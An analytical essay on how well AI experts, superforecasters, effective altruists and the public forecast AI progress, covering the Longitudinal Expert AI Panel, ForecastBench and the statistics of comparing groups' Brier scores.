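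The studies that include AI researchers don't report results separately for EA members. Many experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had attended an EA meetup, and its AI experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI or because ideas common in EA circles led them to expect fast progress. Comparing experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't would help distinguish these explanations, but the answer would be uncertain because there were so few AI experts. The earlier Metaculus group that mixed top forecasters with AI safety experts has no separate scores.

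Newer studies have the same gap. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public, but not EA members. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still listed tracking different types of forecasters' calibration on near-term AI questions as future work.

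AI safety forecasters have made errors in both directions since the survey. The AI Futures Project judged that AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than its scenario had predicted. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI systems that write software on their own had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the project's forecasters had expected. A single year's results could easily have made the same people look too optimistic or too cautious.

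AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and most can't be scored until the year ends. Cotra has also published forecasts for the end of 2026. Her median for the three companies' combined annualised revenue is $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She also listed five tasks that she thinks AI will probably be able to do by then, including organising a child's birthday party, and five that it probably won't, including organising a wedding for 100 guests. She expects to be right about four in each list.

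## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike AI Digest, the Forecasting Research Institute asks separate samples of experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The surveys began in June 2025, and the institute published the first results in November. It plans to run a survey, or wave, about once a month for at least three years. Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, with detailed rules for deciding the answers.

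### Who takes part

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts completed at least one survey in the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy researchers. An expert in this study is therefore someone policymakers might consult about AI, and many of the 339 neither build nor study AI systems.

The institute chose these people for their position and published work rather than their forecasting record. It invited the most cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists had published on AI or technology, attended conferences on the economics of AI, or belonged to a well-known panel of American economists. The industry group came from companies that build the largest models or have raised the most money, and the policy group came from think tanks. Invited experts could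 also recommend others.

Most people on the institute's lists didn't take part. About 11% of the policy researchers completed a survey, compared with 3.5% of the industry professionals. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people first invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute corrects for this by giving their answers more weight, which raises their share to 16%. If the employees who answered hold different views from colleagues who didn't, weighting can't correct for that difference.

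People with ties to effective altruism were more likely to respond. The institute defined these ties broadly, to include anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has had funding from the movement. This group made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Weighting reduces its share to 12%, which the institute reports made no meaningful difference to the overall results. Because the institute recorded these ties, it could later score the affiliated experts separately.

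The superforecasters were recruited through Good Judgment, and 60 of the 67 invited took part. Most of the public sample had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. The institute then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population. Members of the public sample may still be more practised at forecasting than ordinary Americans, so the panel could understate how far the public differs from the experts.

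| | People in the first three waves | Median time per survey | Pay per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | 44 minutes | $167 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 90 minutes | $83 |
| Public | 1,400 | 29 minutes | $8 |

The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, using proper scoring rules. The typical superforecaster spends twice as long on a survey as the typical expert, for half the basic pay. If the superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, their extra effort could be part of the reason.

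Not everyone on the panel answers every wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, who answered questions about AI in science and medicine between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only another 4% in the third. A fair score will have to allow for people who skipped some waves, because the questions differ in difficulty.

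### How the groups' forecasts differ

Experts generally expect faster progress than the public. In the first three waves, the median expert predicted more progress than the median member of the public on 71% of the forecasts that the institute could classify as faster or slower, and less on 21%. The other 9% showed no significant difference. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

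Superforecasters were closer to the experts. Their forecasts did not differ significantly from the experts' in 69% of cases, and in most of the cases where they did, superforecasters predicted less progress. But these percentages partly reflect group sizes. There were only about 60 superforecasters and more than 1,000 members of the public, so a gap with the experts has to be larger to count as significant for superforecasters than for the public.

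The order of the groups also varies from question to question, as these medians from several waves show.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from drugs discovered with AI, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's largest class of data centres, 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
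| Three companies with at most five employees each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Forecasts differed little between the four professions. The institute compared each pair of professions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The institute describes this result as similar to chance, which is reasonable because the comparisons overlap and a few unusual questions could account for the extra 12. Economists were not consistently more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry were not consistently more optimistic.

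Experts disagreed with one another far more than the groups differed from each other. On work hours, a quarter of the experts forecast 9% or less and another quarter forecast 30% or more, so the public's median of 10% was well within the experts' range. When the institute compared randomly chosen experts with randomly chosen members of the public, the expert was 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress. If chance means 50%, this would happen in about 58 pairs out of 100.

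The superforecasters have since become less cautious. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than the experts did, with a median date of 2047 against 2050. Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that it exists.

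These forecasts show what each group believes, but not which is most accurate. If autonomous vehicles provide 9% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, the superforecasters will have been closest and the experts furthest, while at 19% the order will be reversed.

### Early results

Most of the panel's questions have not resolved, but AI has already far exceeded one forecast. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

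The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 achieved its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Later models could score lower on a harder set, although the question can no longer resolve below 33%. The set is also small. A reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

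The experts' 14% therefore amounts to about two of the 15 problems, three fewer than the best model solved. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The experts did miss, but this is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The result also can't be used to rank the groups, because the institute's post gives no 2026 median for the superforecasters or the public.

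A second question allows a comparison of all three groups. METR estimates the length of the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, and panelists forecast what it would be at the end of the year.

| | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
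| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |
| METR's result on 8 May | 3 hours 6 minutes |

With more than seven months left, AI had nearly reached the experts' and superforecasters' medians and had already passed the public's. All three medians may well prove too low, but they are so close together that the groups will differ little in accuracy. If the record reaches six hours, the experts' median will be wrong by 2.6 hours, the superforecasters' by 2.5 and the public's by 3. METR also published its result three days before the survey closed, so a few late respondents could have seen it, as some of AI Digest's respondents had seen the news about o3.

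The same survey asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, and here the medians are far apart: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. These dates are hard to reconcile with the forecasts for 2026. The record would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by December, and at that rate it would pass eight hours in September 2027. Even at the public's slower rate, it would reach eight hours by the end of 2027.

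Panelists may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Or they may have answered the two questions without checking one against the other, as AI researchers in 2016 gave different forecasts when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. Either way, the eight-hour question is the better test of the groups. If AI reaches that level in 2027, the superforecasters' median will be one year too late, the experts' three years and the public's ten.

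A third question shows how much can depend on exact wording. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. If the order had come before the release, the question might have resolved almost immediately.

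The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published any scores by group, though it should already have a few results to score, since some of the panel's questions concerned the end of 2025. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the wave that ended in July 2026 and gives only new forecasts, on subjects such as life expectancy and economic growth. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and the public was much less accurate, but the new panel has different experts and asks mostly about AI.

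### The dispute over the scenario question

The institute corrected its description of one forecast within weeks of the launch. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

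But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A reader of the launch announcement pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The blogger titotal agreed, discussed the problem with the institute and published a detailed explanation.

Suppose one expert is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23% if asked for the share they expect on average, but the first expert sees no chance of a majority, while the second sees a 23% chance.

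The same reader had also objected that the announcement left out the words "most closely". Someone could choose the rapid scenario as the nearest of the three without believing that AI had done everything in it.

The institute accepted both criticisms and revised its text to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world. This weakens one of its arguments, because it had used the 23% as evidence that experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies. A low predicted vote still suggests that experts expect slower progress, but it doesn't show how likely they think rapid progress is.

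Given the correction, researchers can score the forecast in 2030 by comparing the predicted 23% with the actual vote, but they can't treat the 23% as a probability and calculate an ordinary Brier score. The outcome will also depend on who is still on the panel, since its members will decide which scenario came true.

### Good Judgment's objection

The other dispute concerns the fifth wave's forecasts about ForecastBench, published in February 2026. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting because their median date for AI to beat superforecasters' score was the earliest. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the word "bullish".

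Many superforecasters expected AI to pass the benchmark early, but for reasons unrelated to general forecasting skill. The superforecasters' score dates from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. Many of these concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one could eventually pass the mark by luck. The institute's full report included these concerns, but the summary mentioned only that people debated the significance of the achievement.

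Both descriptions are partly right. The superforecasters did predict an earlier date than the other groups for AI to beat their score, and the institute reported the dates correctly. But someone can think AI will soon win a particular contest without being optimistic about AI forecasting in general. The 2028 median is not a forecast of when AI will replace skilled human forecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy, and acknowledged some of the same limits. The comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and the margins of error overlap. For one entrant, Cassi AI, a test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data show no clear difference. The new round of superforecaster predictions planned for this autumn should help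 address the main complaint in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that AI systems and superforecasters haven't answered the same questions.

AI has matched the superforecasters' score but not clearly passed it, so the panel's question remains open. If AI clearly passes it in 2027, the superforecasters' median forecast will have been one year too late, the experts' three years and the public's six. The superforecasters would then have been the most accurate of the three groups, although many of them distrusted the benchmark.

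### Forecasts of AI's economic effects

Some members of the institute's team also worked on a larger survey about the economy, published in 2026 as a working paper by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They usually combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts", so in this survey the term excludes the academic computer scientists on the monthly panel.

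The survey took about eight hours on average. Experts received $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, while members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. The additional prizes were for the best written explanations, not for accuracy. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for these differences but left the other groups unweighted.

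Respondents forecast the US economy, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts. Growth rates are annual averages over the five years before each date, and the labour force includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
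| Growth to 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth to 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 5-year average of 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The groups differ most on the forecasts that will be hardest to score. The largest gap between their growth forecasts, 3.5% versus 5.3%, is for a scenario in which AI progress is rapid by 2030. Every group thought this was the least likely of the three scenarios, with economists giving it 14% and superforecasters 12.6%. The forecasts can be scored only if that scenario happens, and not until 2050. Growth to 2030 will be known much sooner, but the groups' medians for it are within 0.1 percentage points of one another.

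That result could still show whether all four groups were right to depart from standard economic forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% with nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and other organisations. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%. If growth averages 2%, all four groups will have been too optimistic, and the standard forecasts will have been more accurate.

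The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet expected economic growth to stay close to its recent rate. Their most common explanation was that new technologies take a long time to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. Karger and colleagues estimated that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different views of AI progress. People who forecast AI benchmarks well could therefore still forecast economic growth poorly, and the economists' forecasts need a separate test.

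## Why the studies rank the groups differently

Few of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions have resolved, so for now any ranking of the groups rests on the studies below.

| Study | Forecasts made | Groups | Questions | Same questions? | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's political experts | From the 1980s | Experts, undergraduates | Politics and economics | Yes | Experts, though extrapolation beat them |
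| Hamilton College | 2007–2008 | 26 pundits | Their own predictions | No | 16 of 26 no different from a coin flip |
| Good Judgment Project | 2013–2014 | Volunteers, intelligence analysts | 139, mostly geopolitics | Yes, but analysts chose which to answer | Volunteers with the best algorithm; level when both used markets |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | AI researchers | 32 AI tasks | No other group | 1% better than a constant forecast |
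| Covid-19 survey | 2020 | Experts, laypeople | 4 quantities | Yes | Experts |
| Steinhardt's second round | 2022 | Steinhardt, Metaculus, Hypermind | 2 benchmarks | Yes, but Hypermind closed four weeks later | Metaculus, narrowly |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters, domain experts, public | 38 resolved | Yes | Superforecasters and experts level, public far behind |
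| ForecastBench | 2024 | Superforecasters, public | 200 | Yes | Superforecasters |
| AI Digest survey | 2024–2025 | People with short and long AI timelines | 5 benchmarks | Yes, but people could skip some | Level |
| METR's programming trial | 2025 | Developers, economists, machine learning experts | 1 result | Yes, in different units | Developers, though all were far off |
| Laboratory trial | 2025–2026 | Superforecasters, biosecurity experts, virologists | 2 success rates | Yes | Superforecasters, within chance |

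Only the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the laboratory trial scored superforecasters and domain experts separately on the same questions, and neither found a significant overall difference between the two groups. The public, or the students who stood in for it, came last in all four studies that included them. The studies therefore contradict one another less than they seem to. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in participants and questions, and from luck.

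### Who belongs to each group

The studies chose their experts by very different rules. AI Impacts surveyed only conference authors, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel recruits from a wider range of backgrounds. Its second wave included 277 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people in industry. Computer scientists and people in industry made up only 43% of the panel. Its median could therefore differ from that of a conference survey even if AI researchers gave the same answers to both.

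The label "top forecaster" is no more precise. Leech and Yagudin mention that in the CSET Foretell tournament, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than the "top forecaster" team's. Asking people how expert they are doesn't solve the problem either. Yagudin later quoted a paper in which such answers were useless for predicting who would be consistently accurate.

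A group's forecast also depends on which of its members answer the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. If people on one side are more willing to answer, the group's forecast moves towards their view.

Who chooses to respond can affect a group's measured accuracy. In the panel's early responses, people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. If they gave a milestone a 60% chance and everyone else gave it 30%, the average forecast would be 34% among everyone invited but 38% among those who answered. If AI then reached the milestone, the experts' Brier score would improve from 0.43 to 0.38, even though no individual forecast had changed. The Forecasting Research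 Institute weights responses to correct for this, but AI Digest and the covid-19 researchers recruited through social media, so they had no list of invited people to compare with their respondents.

Overlap between groups also makes them harder to compare. Many of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism (EA) meetup, so a researcher comparing experts with EA members could put the same people in either group or both. Suppose each group has 100 members, including 40 who belong to both. If the other 60 experts beat the other 60 EA members by an average of 0.05, the measured gap is only 0.03, because the 40 shared members contribute equally to both averages. The researcher could leave out the 40, but experts with no connection to effective altruism may not be typical experts.

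The experts and superforecasters had no members in common, but they shared information in the tournament's later stages, which could have narrowed the gap between their scores.

### Which questions they answer

A group often has an advantage on subjects it already knows, as the covid-19 experts probably did on fatality rates. The virologists' poor forecasts in the laboratory trial show that familiarity doesn't guarantee accuracy.

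The mix of question topics can reverse a ranking even if nobody's skill changes. Suppose AI experts beat superforecasters by 0.05 on AI questions and trail them by 0.01 on everything else. The two groups tie when one question in six is about AI. If AI makes up 10% of the questions, the superforecasters lead by 0.004, and if it makes up 30%, the experts lead by 0.008. Each result is correct for its own set of questions, but neither establishes which group forecasts better in general.

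MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers whether scores from different tournaments could be made comparable by dividing each one by the score of someone who always forecasts the historical frequency. With rain forecasts, the same error would then count for more in a dry town than in a rainy one, because the dry town's baseline score is smaller. He concludes that there is no fair way to make the comparison.

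The form of the question also affects forecasts, since AI researchers in 2016 implied faster progress when they answered in years than when they answered in probabilities.

### Expecting fast progress

A group that always expects fast progress will do well in a fast year, even if it can't tell which milestones AI will reach. Suppose two groups forecast 20 milestones a year. The optimistic group gives every milestone a 70% chance. The selective group gives 50% to the ten it thinks most likely and 10% to the other ten.

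AI reaches 14 milestones in the fast year, including all ten of the selective group's favourites. In the slow year, it reaches only four, all of them favourites.

| | Optimists' Brier score | Selective group's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast year, 14 of 20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Slow year, 4 of 20 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The selective group was much better in both years at telling which milestones would happen. The optimists gave every milestone the same probability, so their discrimination was zero. But they were perfectly calibrated in the fast year, when 70% of the milestones happened, and this was enough to give them the better score. A researcher who scored only that year would conclude that the optimists were the better forecasters.

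The Forecasting Research Institute found that the specialists' higher expectations made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. If the tournament had asked about only one of these topics, the choice of topic would have determined which group looked better at forecasting.

The optimists were right about the overall pace in the fast year, which may be what a planner most needs to know. Their win is weaker evidence that they will be accurate next year, because a group that forecasts 70% every year would have won whether or not it foresaw the acceleration.

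Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found a similar effect in a simulated tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. Half the contestants tended to give probabilities that were too high, and the other half tended to give ones that were too low. When about as many events occurred as the true probabilities implied, one of the most accurate contestants was likely to win. When many more or many fewer occurred, some of the biased contestants did better by luck.

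### When and how often they answer

People who forecast later have more information, which can move their group's ranking in either direction. Some people answered AI Digest's survey after the o3 announcement, and the organisers updated the scores displayed in the survey several weeks after it opened. Epoch AI noticed that some respondents who expected slow progress on SWE-bench Verified still seemed to be starting from 55%, not from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3. Two people who both expected a gain of 20 points could therefore have forecast 75% and about 92%. The result was 80.9%, so the person with the older figure would have been closer.

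Timing has an extreme effect on results when researchers test an AI system's forecasting on events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcomes often leaks into such tests, and it casts doubt on claims based on them that AI beats superforecasters.

When a tournament averages daily scores, as the Good Judgment Project's did, someone who joins late can avoid the days when the outcome was hardest to predict. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens at the end. Ann forecasts 50% for the first 90 days and 95% for the last ten, which gives her an average Brier score of 0.225. Ben makes his first forecast on day 91, also 95%, and scores 0.0025.

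The organisers of the tournament described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) dealt with this by giving latecomers, for the days they missed, the median score of the forecasters in their part of the experiment. If the median forecaster said 50% for those 90 days, Ben would also score 0.225. This removes his advantage, but it also moves the score of a group with many latecomers closer to everyone else's.

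People who choose their own questions, as the analysts in the Good Judgment Project comparison did, can also improve their average by skipping hard ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of another forecasting site, treats raw Brier scores as misleading for this reason. It subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation, so each forecast is scored relative to other people's forecasts of the same event. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a similar method and limits some of its analysis to people who forecast on at least ten questions in a season.

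These adjustments help, but the result depends on who else answered. A Brier score of 0.20 is average if the other forecasters also averaged 0.20, but good if they averaged 0.30. If only the strongest forecasters attempt a hard question, matching their average may show more skill than beating the average on an easier question.

Unequal effort is harder to correct for, because no adjustment to the ForecastBench scores can show how the public would have done with the same time and pay as the superforecasters.

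### Comparing medians from groups of different sizes

A group's median becomes more reliable as more people join, even if the newcomers are no more skilled. The effect is easiest to calculate for the mean. Suppose the group as a whole is off by $b$, and individual forecasts vary around the group's view with variance $v$. If $m$ people forecast independently, the expected penalty for error in their mean is

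$$b^2+\frac{v}{m}.$$

With a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, $v$ is 0.04, and the second term falls from 0.04 for one person to 0.008 for five, 0.004 for ten and 0.001 for thirty. Adding people does not reduce $b$, so a large group that shares a mistaken belief will still be wrong.

In the tournament, five to nine AI experts answered some of the long-run questions, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. On these figures, the superforecasters' larger numbers would improve their expected score by 0.003 to 0.007, a small advantage but enough to matter if the groups are otherwise close. The advantage could be slightly larger, because the median usually varies somewhat more than the mean from sample to sample.

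Adding forecasters beyond the first ten improves accuracy only slightly. A discussion of *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* also reports that, in real forecasts, the Brier score improves slowly after the tenth forecaster. One participant suggested that questions with few forecasters do surprisingly well because a site's most active and skilled users answer them. If so, the raw scores understate the benefit of a larger crowd, because the smaller crowds are more skilled.

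Comparing one forecaster with a crowd makes a much bigger difference. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it unfairly compared a single AI model's forecast with the median forecast of many superforecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies now define superforecaster-level accuracy as the accuracy of several professionals' combined forecast. Few individual superforecasters would reach that level.

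### Disputed outcomes

When an outcome is disputed, a lenient ruling tends to favour whichever group expected more progress, and a strict one tends to favour the other. In a survey with few questions, such as the 2016 survey with its 32 tasks, one such ruling can reverse a close ranking.

A numerical result can be just as uncertain. AI Digest's median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the recorded result was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The median forecast may therefore have been too low, and people who forecast 1.3 might have been closer to what AI could do, though further from the recorded result.

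### How many questions it takes

Even if a study avoids all these problems, a worse group can win by luck. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who is always off by ten percentage points. On events close to even odds, the worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

MacKay won by 0.002 in his mathematics department's contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. His rule of thumb is that we can be almost certain the winner is the best forecaster only if the lead is more than 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

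*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, written by a Metaculus employee, describes a similar test with 1,000 simulated tournaments. A perfect forecaster competed against others whose probabilities contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time in a 50-question tournament. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time.

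A reader asked whether anyone should care about a difference too small to detect in 100 questions. The author replied that being consistently off by ten points matters, and that even an error that large is hard to detect with standard tests. I think this is right for AI, where the difference between a 5% and a 15% chance of a dangerous capability could change what a government does.

Luck matters more when there are many contestants. Aldous also simulated a 100-question tournament with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical forecasts and so had nearly identical scores, while the less accurate ones made many different errors, and a few happened to err in the right direction. Aldous warns that real forecasters share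 evidence and therefore errors, and that his model leaves this out. But his result is a good reason not to judge a group by its single best member.

The results of real contests also vary from one round to the next. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares professional forecasters with AI bots in four successive quarters, using almost the same method each time. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 (p = 0.036) and by 8.9 in the fourth (p = 0.079). These two results are entirely compatible, but only the first is statistically significant, so whether a report found a significant difference would depend on which quarter it covered. In the next two quarters the gap was 17.7 and 20.0 points, both clearly significant.

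A rough calculation gives the number of questions needed to compare two groups. Suppose the true gap in their Brier scores is 0.03, about the same as the gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench. On any one question the gap may be much larger or may favour the other group, so suppose its standard deviation is 0.15. MacKay's formula implies a standard deviation of about this size when the two groups' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points on events close to even odds.

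The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The values for these two requirements are 0.84 and 1.96, so the number of independent questions is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times0.15}{0.03}\right)^2=196.$$

Halving the gap to 0.015 would raise the number of questions needed to 784. With only 38 independent questions, as in the tournament, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.03 would be about 23%. One group could therefore be noticeably better even though the tournament found no significant difference between its experts and superforecasters.

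### Why AI milestones move together

The calculation above assumes that the questions are independent, but AI milestones often aren't. A better training method can raise language models' scores in mathematics, programming and reading comprehension within a few months. Epoch AI observes that even the computer-use and mathematics benchmarks in AI Digest's survey correlate closely with the other three, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. If that capability improves faster than expected, many forecasts will be too low for the same reason.

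This affects the comparison between groups as well as their individual scores. If the experts give an event probability $a$ and the superforecasters give it $b$, the experts' lead on that question is

$$(b-X)^2-(a-X)^2=(a-b)(2X-a-b),$$

where $X$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The only thing in this formula that the forecasters don't control is $X$. If the experts give higher probabilities on every question, their leads on any two questions therefore have exactly the same correlation as the two outcomes. One advance that brings several milestones forward gives the experts a lead on all of them at once. If the experts were higher on some questions and lower on others, part of this effect would cancel out.

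When every pair of questions has a correlation of $r$, the effective number of questions is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The table shows the smallest gap in Brier scores that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming a correlation of 0.05 and the same standard deviation of 0.15.

| Questions | Detectable gap if independent | Effective number if correlated | Detectable gap if correlated |
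|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.068 | 13.3 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 16.8 | 0.102 |
| 196 | 0.030 | 18.2 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 19.6 | 0.095 |

The effective number of questions stays below 20, however many the researcher adds. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 adds fewer than three effective ones. Even an unlimited number of questions would give only about a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 0.03. Getting the equivalent of 196 independent questions would require a correlation below about 0.005.

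Even a modest advance can produce a correlation of about 0.05 between any two milestones. This would happen if, for example, a new training method had a 30% chance of arriving this year and would raise each milestone's probability from 24% to 47%. If the method would instead raise each probability from 10% to 80%, the correlation would be 0.48, and even a thousand milestones would provide only about as much information as two independent ones. The four AI outcomes in the tournament may have been closer to this second case, because they all depended on better language models.

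Real questions won't all be equally correlated with each other. The price of hydrogen probably has little to do with a model's score on a mathematics test, so the tournament's 38 questions may provide more information than 13 independent ones would. But the questions from other fields are of little help in comparing who forecasts AI best.

Ignoring the correlation can also make a chance difference between groups look like a difference in skill. Suppose two groups are equally good on average, and a researcher scores them on 196 questions with a correlation of 0.05. A researcher who treats the questions as independent and uses the usual 5% test will find a "significant" difference more than half the time.

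## How a fair comparison could be run

A fair comparison would put new questions to the same groups every few months for several years. Adding questions to a single survey soon stops helping, because one advance in AI can decide many of them at once. The design below includes AI researchers, superforecasters, effective altruism (EA) members, pundits and the public. Its sample sizes, question counts and dollar amounts are illustrative.

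### Who takes part

The organisers should publish a membership rule for each group before they invite anyone. Otherwise they could move a borderline person with a good record into the group they favour, perhaps without meaning to. The rules should rely on facts an outsider can check, because people are poor judges of their own expertise.

| Group | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | Published at a leading machine learning conference in the past three years, or does technical work at a company that trains large models |
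| Superforecasters | Finished in the top 2% of an earlier tournament with at least 100 scored questions |
| EA members | Attended an EA conference or belonged to a local EA group in the past two years |
| Pundits | Published or broadcast at least ten comments on AI in the past year |
| Public | Drawn at random from the adult population |

The organisers would then invite people at random from each list, compare those who accepted with those who declined, and publish the response rates.

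Some people, such as an AI researcher who goes to EA conferences, will qualify for two groups. The main comparison should leave them out, and a second one should count them in both groups. If the results differ, these people account for the difference, and readers can decide which comparison suits their question.

Superforecasters have an advantage because they are the only group chosen for accuracy. To allow for this, the organisers could use the first few rounds to find the most accurate tenth of each of the other groups, then compare those people with superforecasters in later rounds. Reusing the early rounds for the comparison would reward luck in those rounds.

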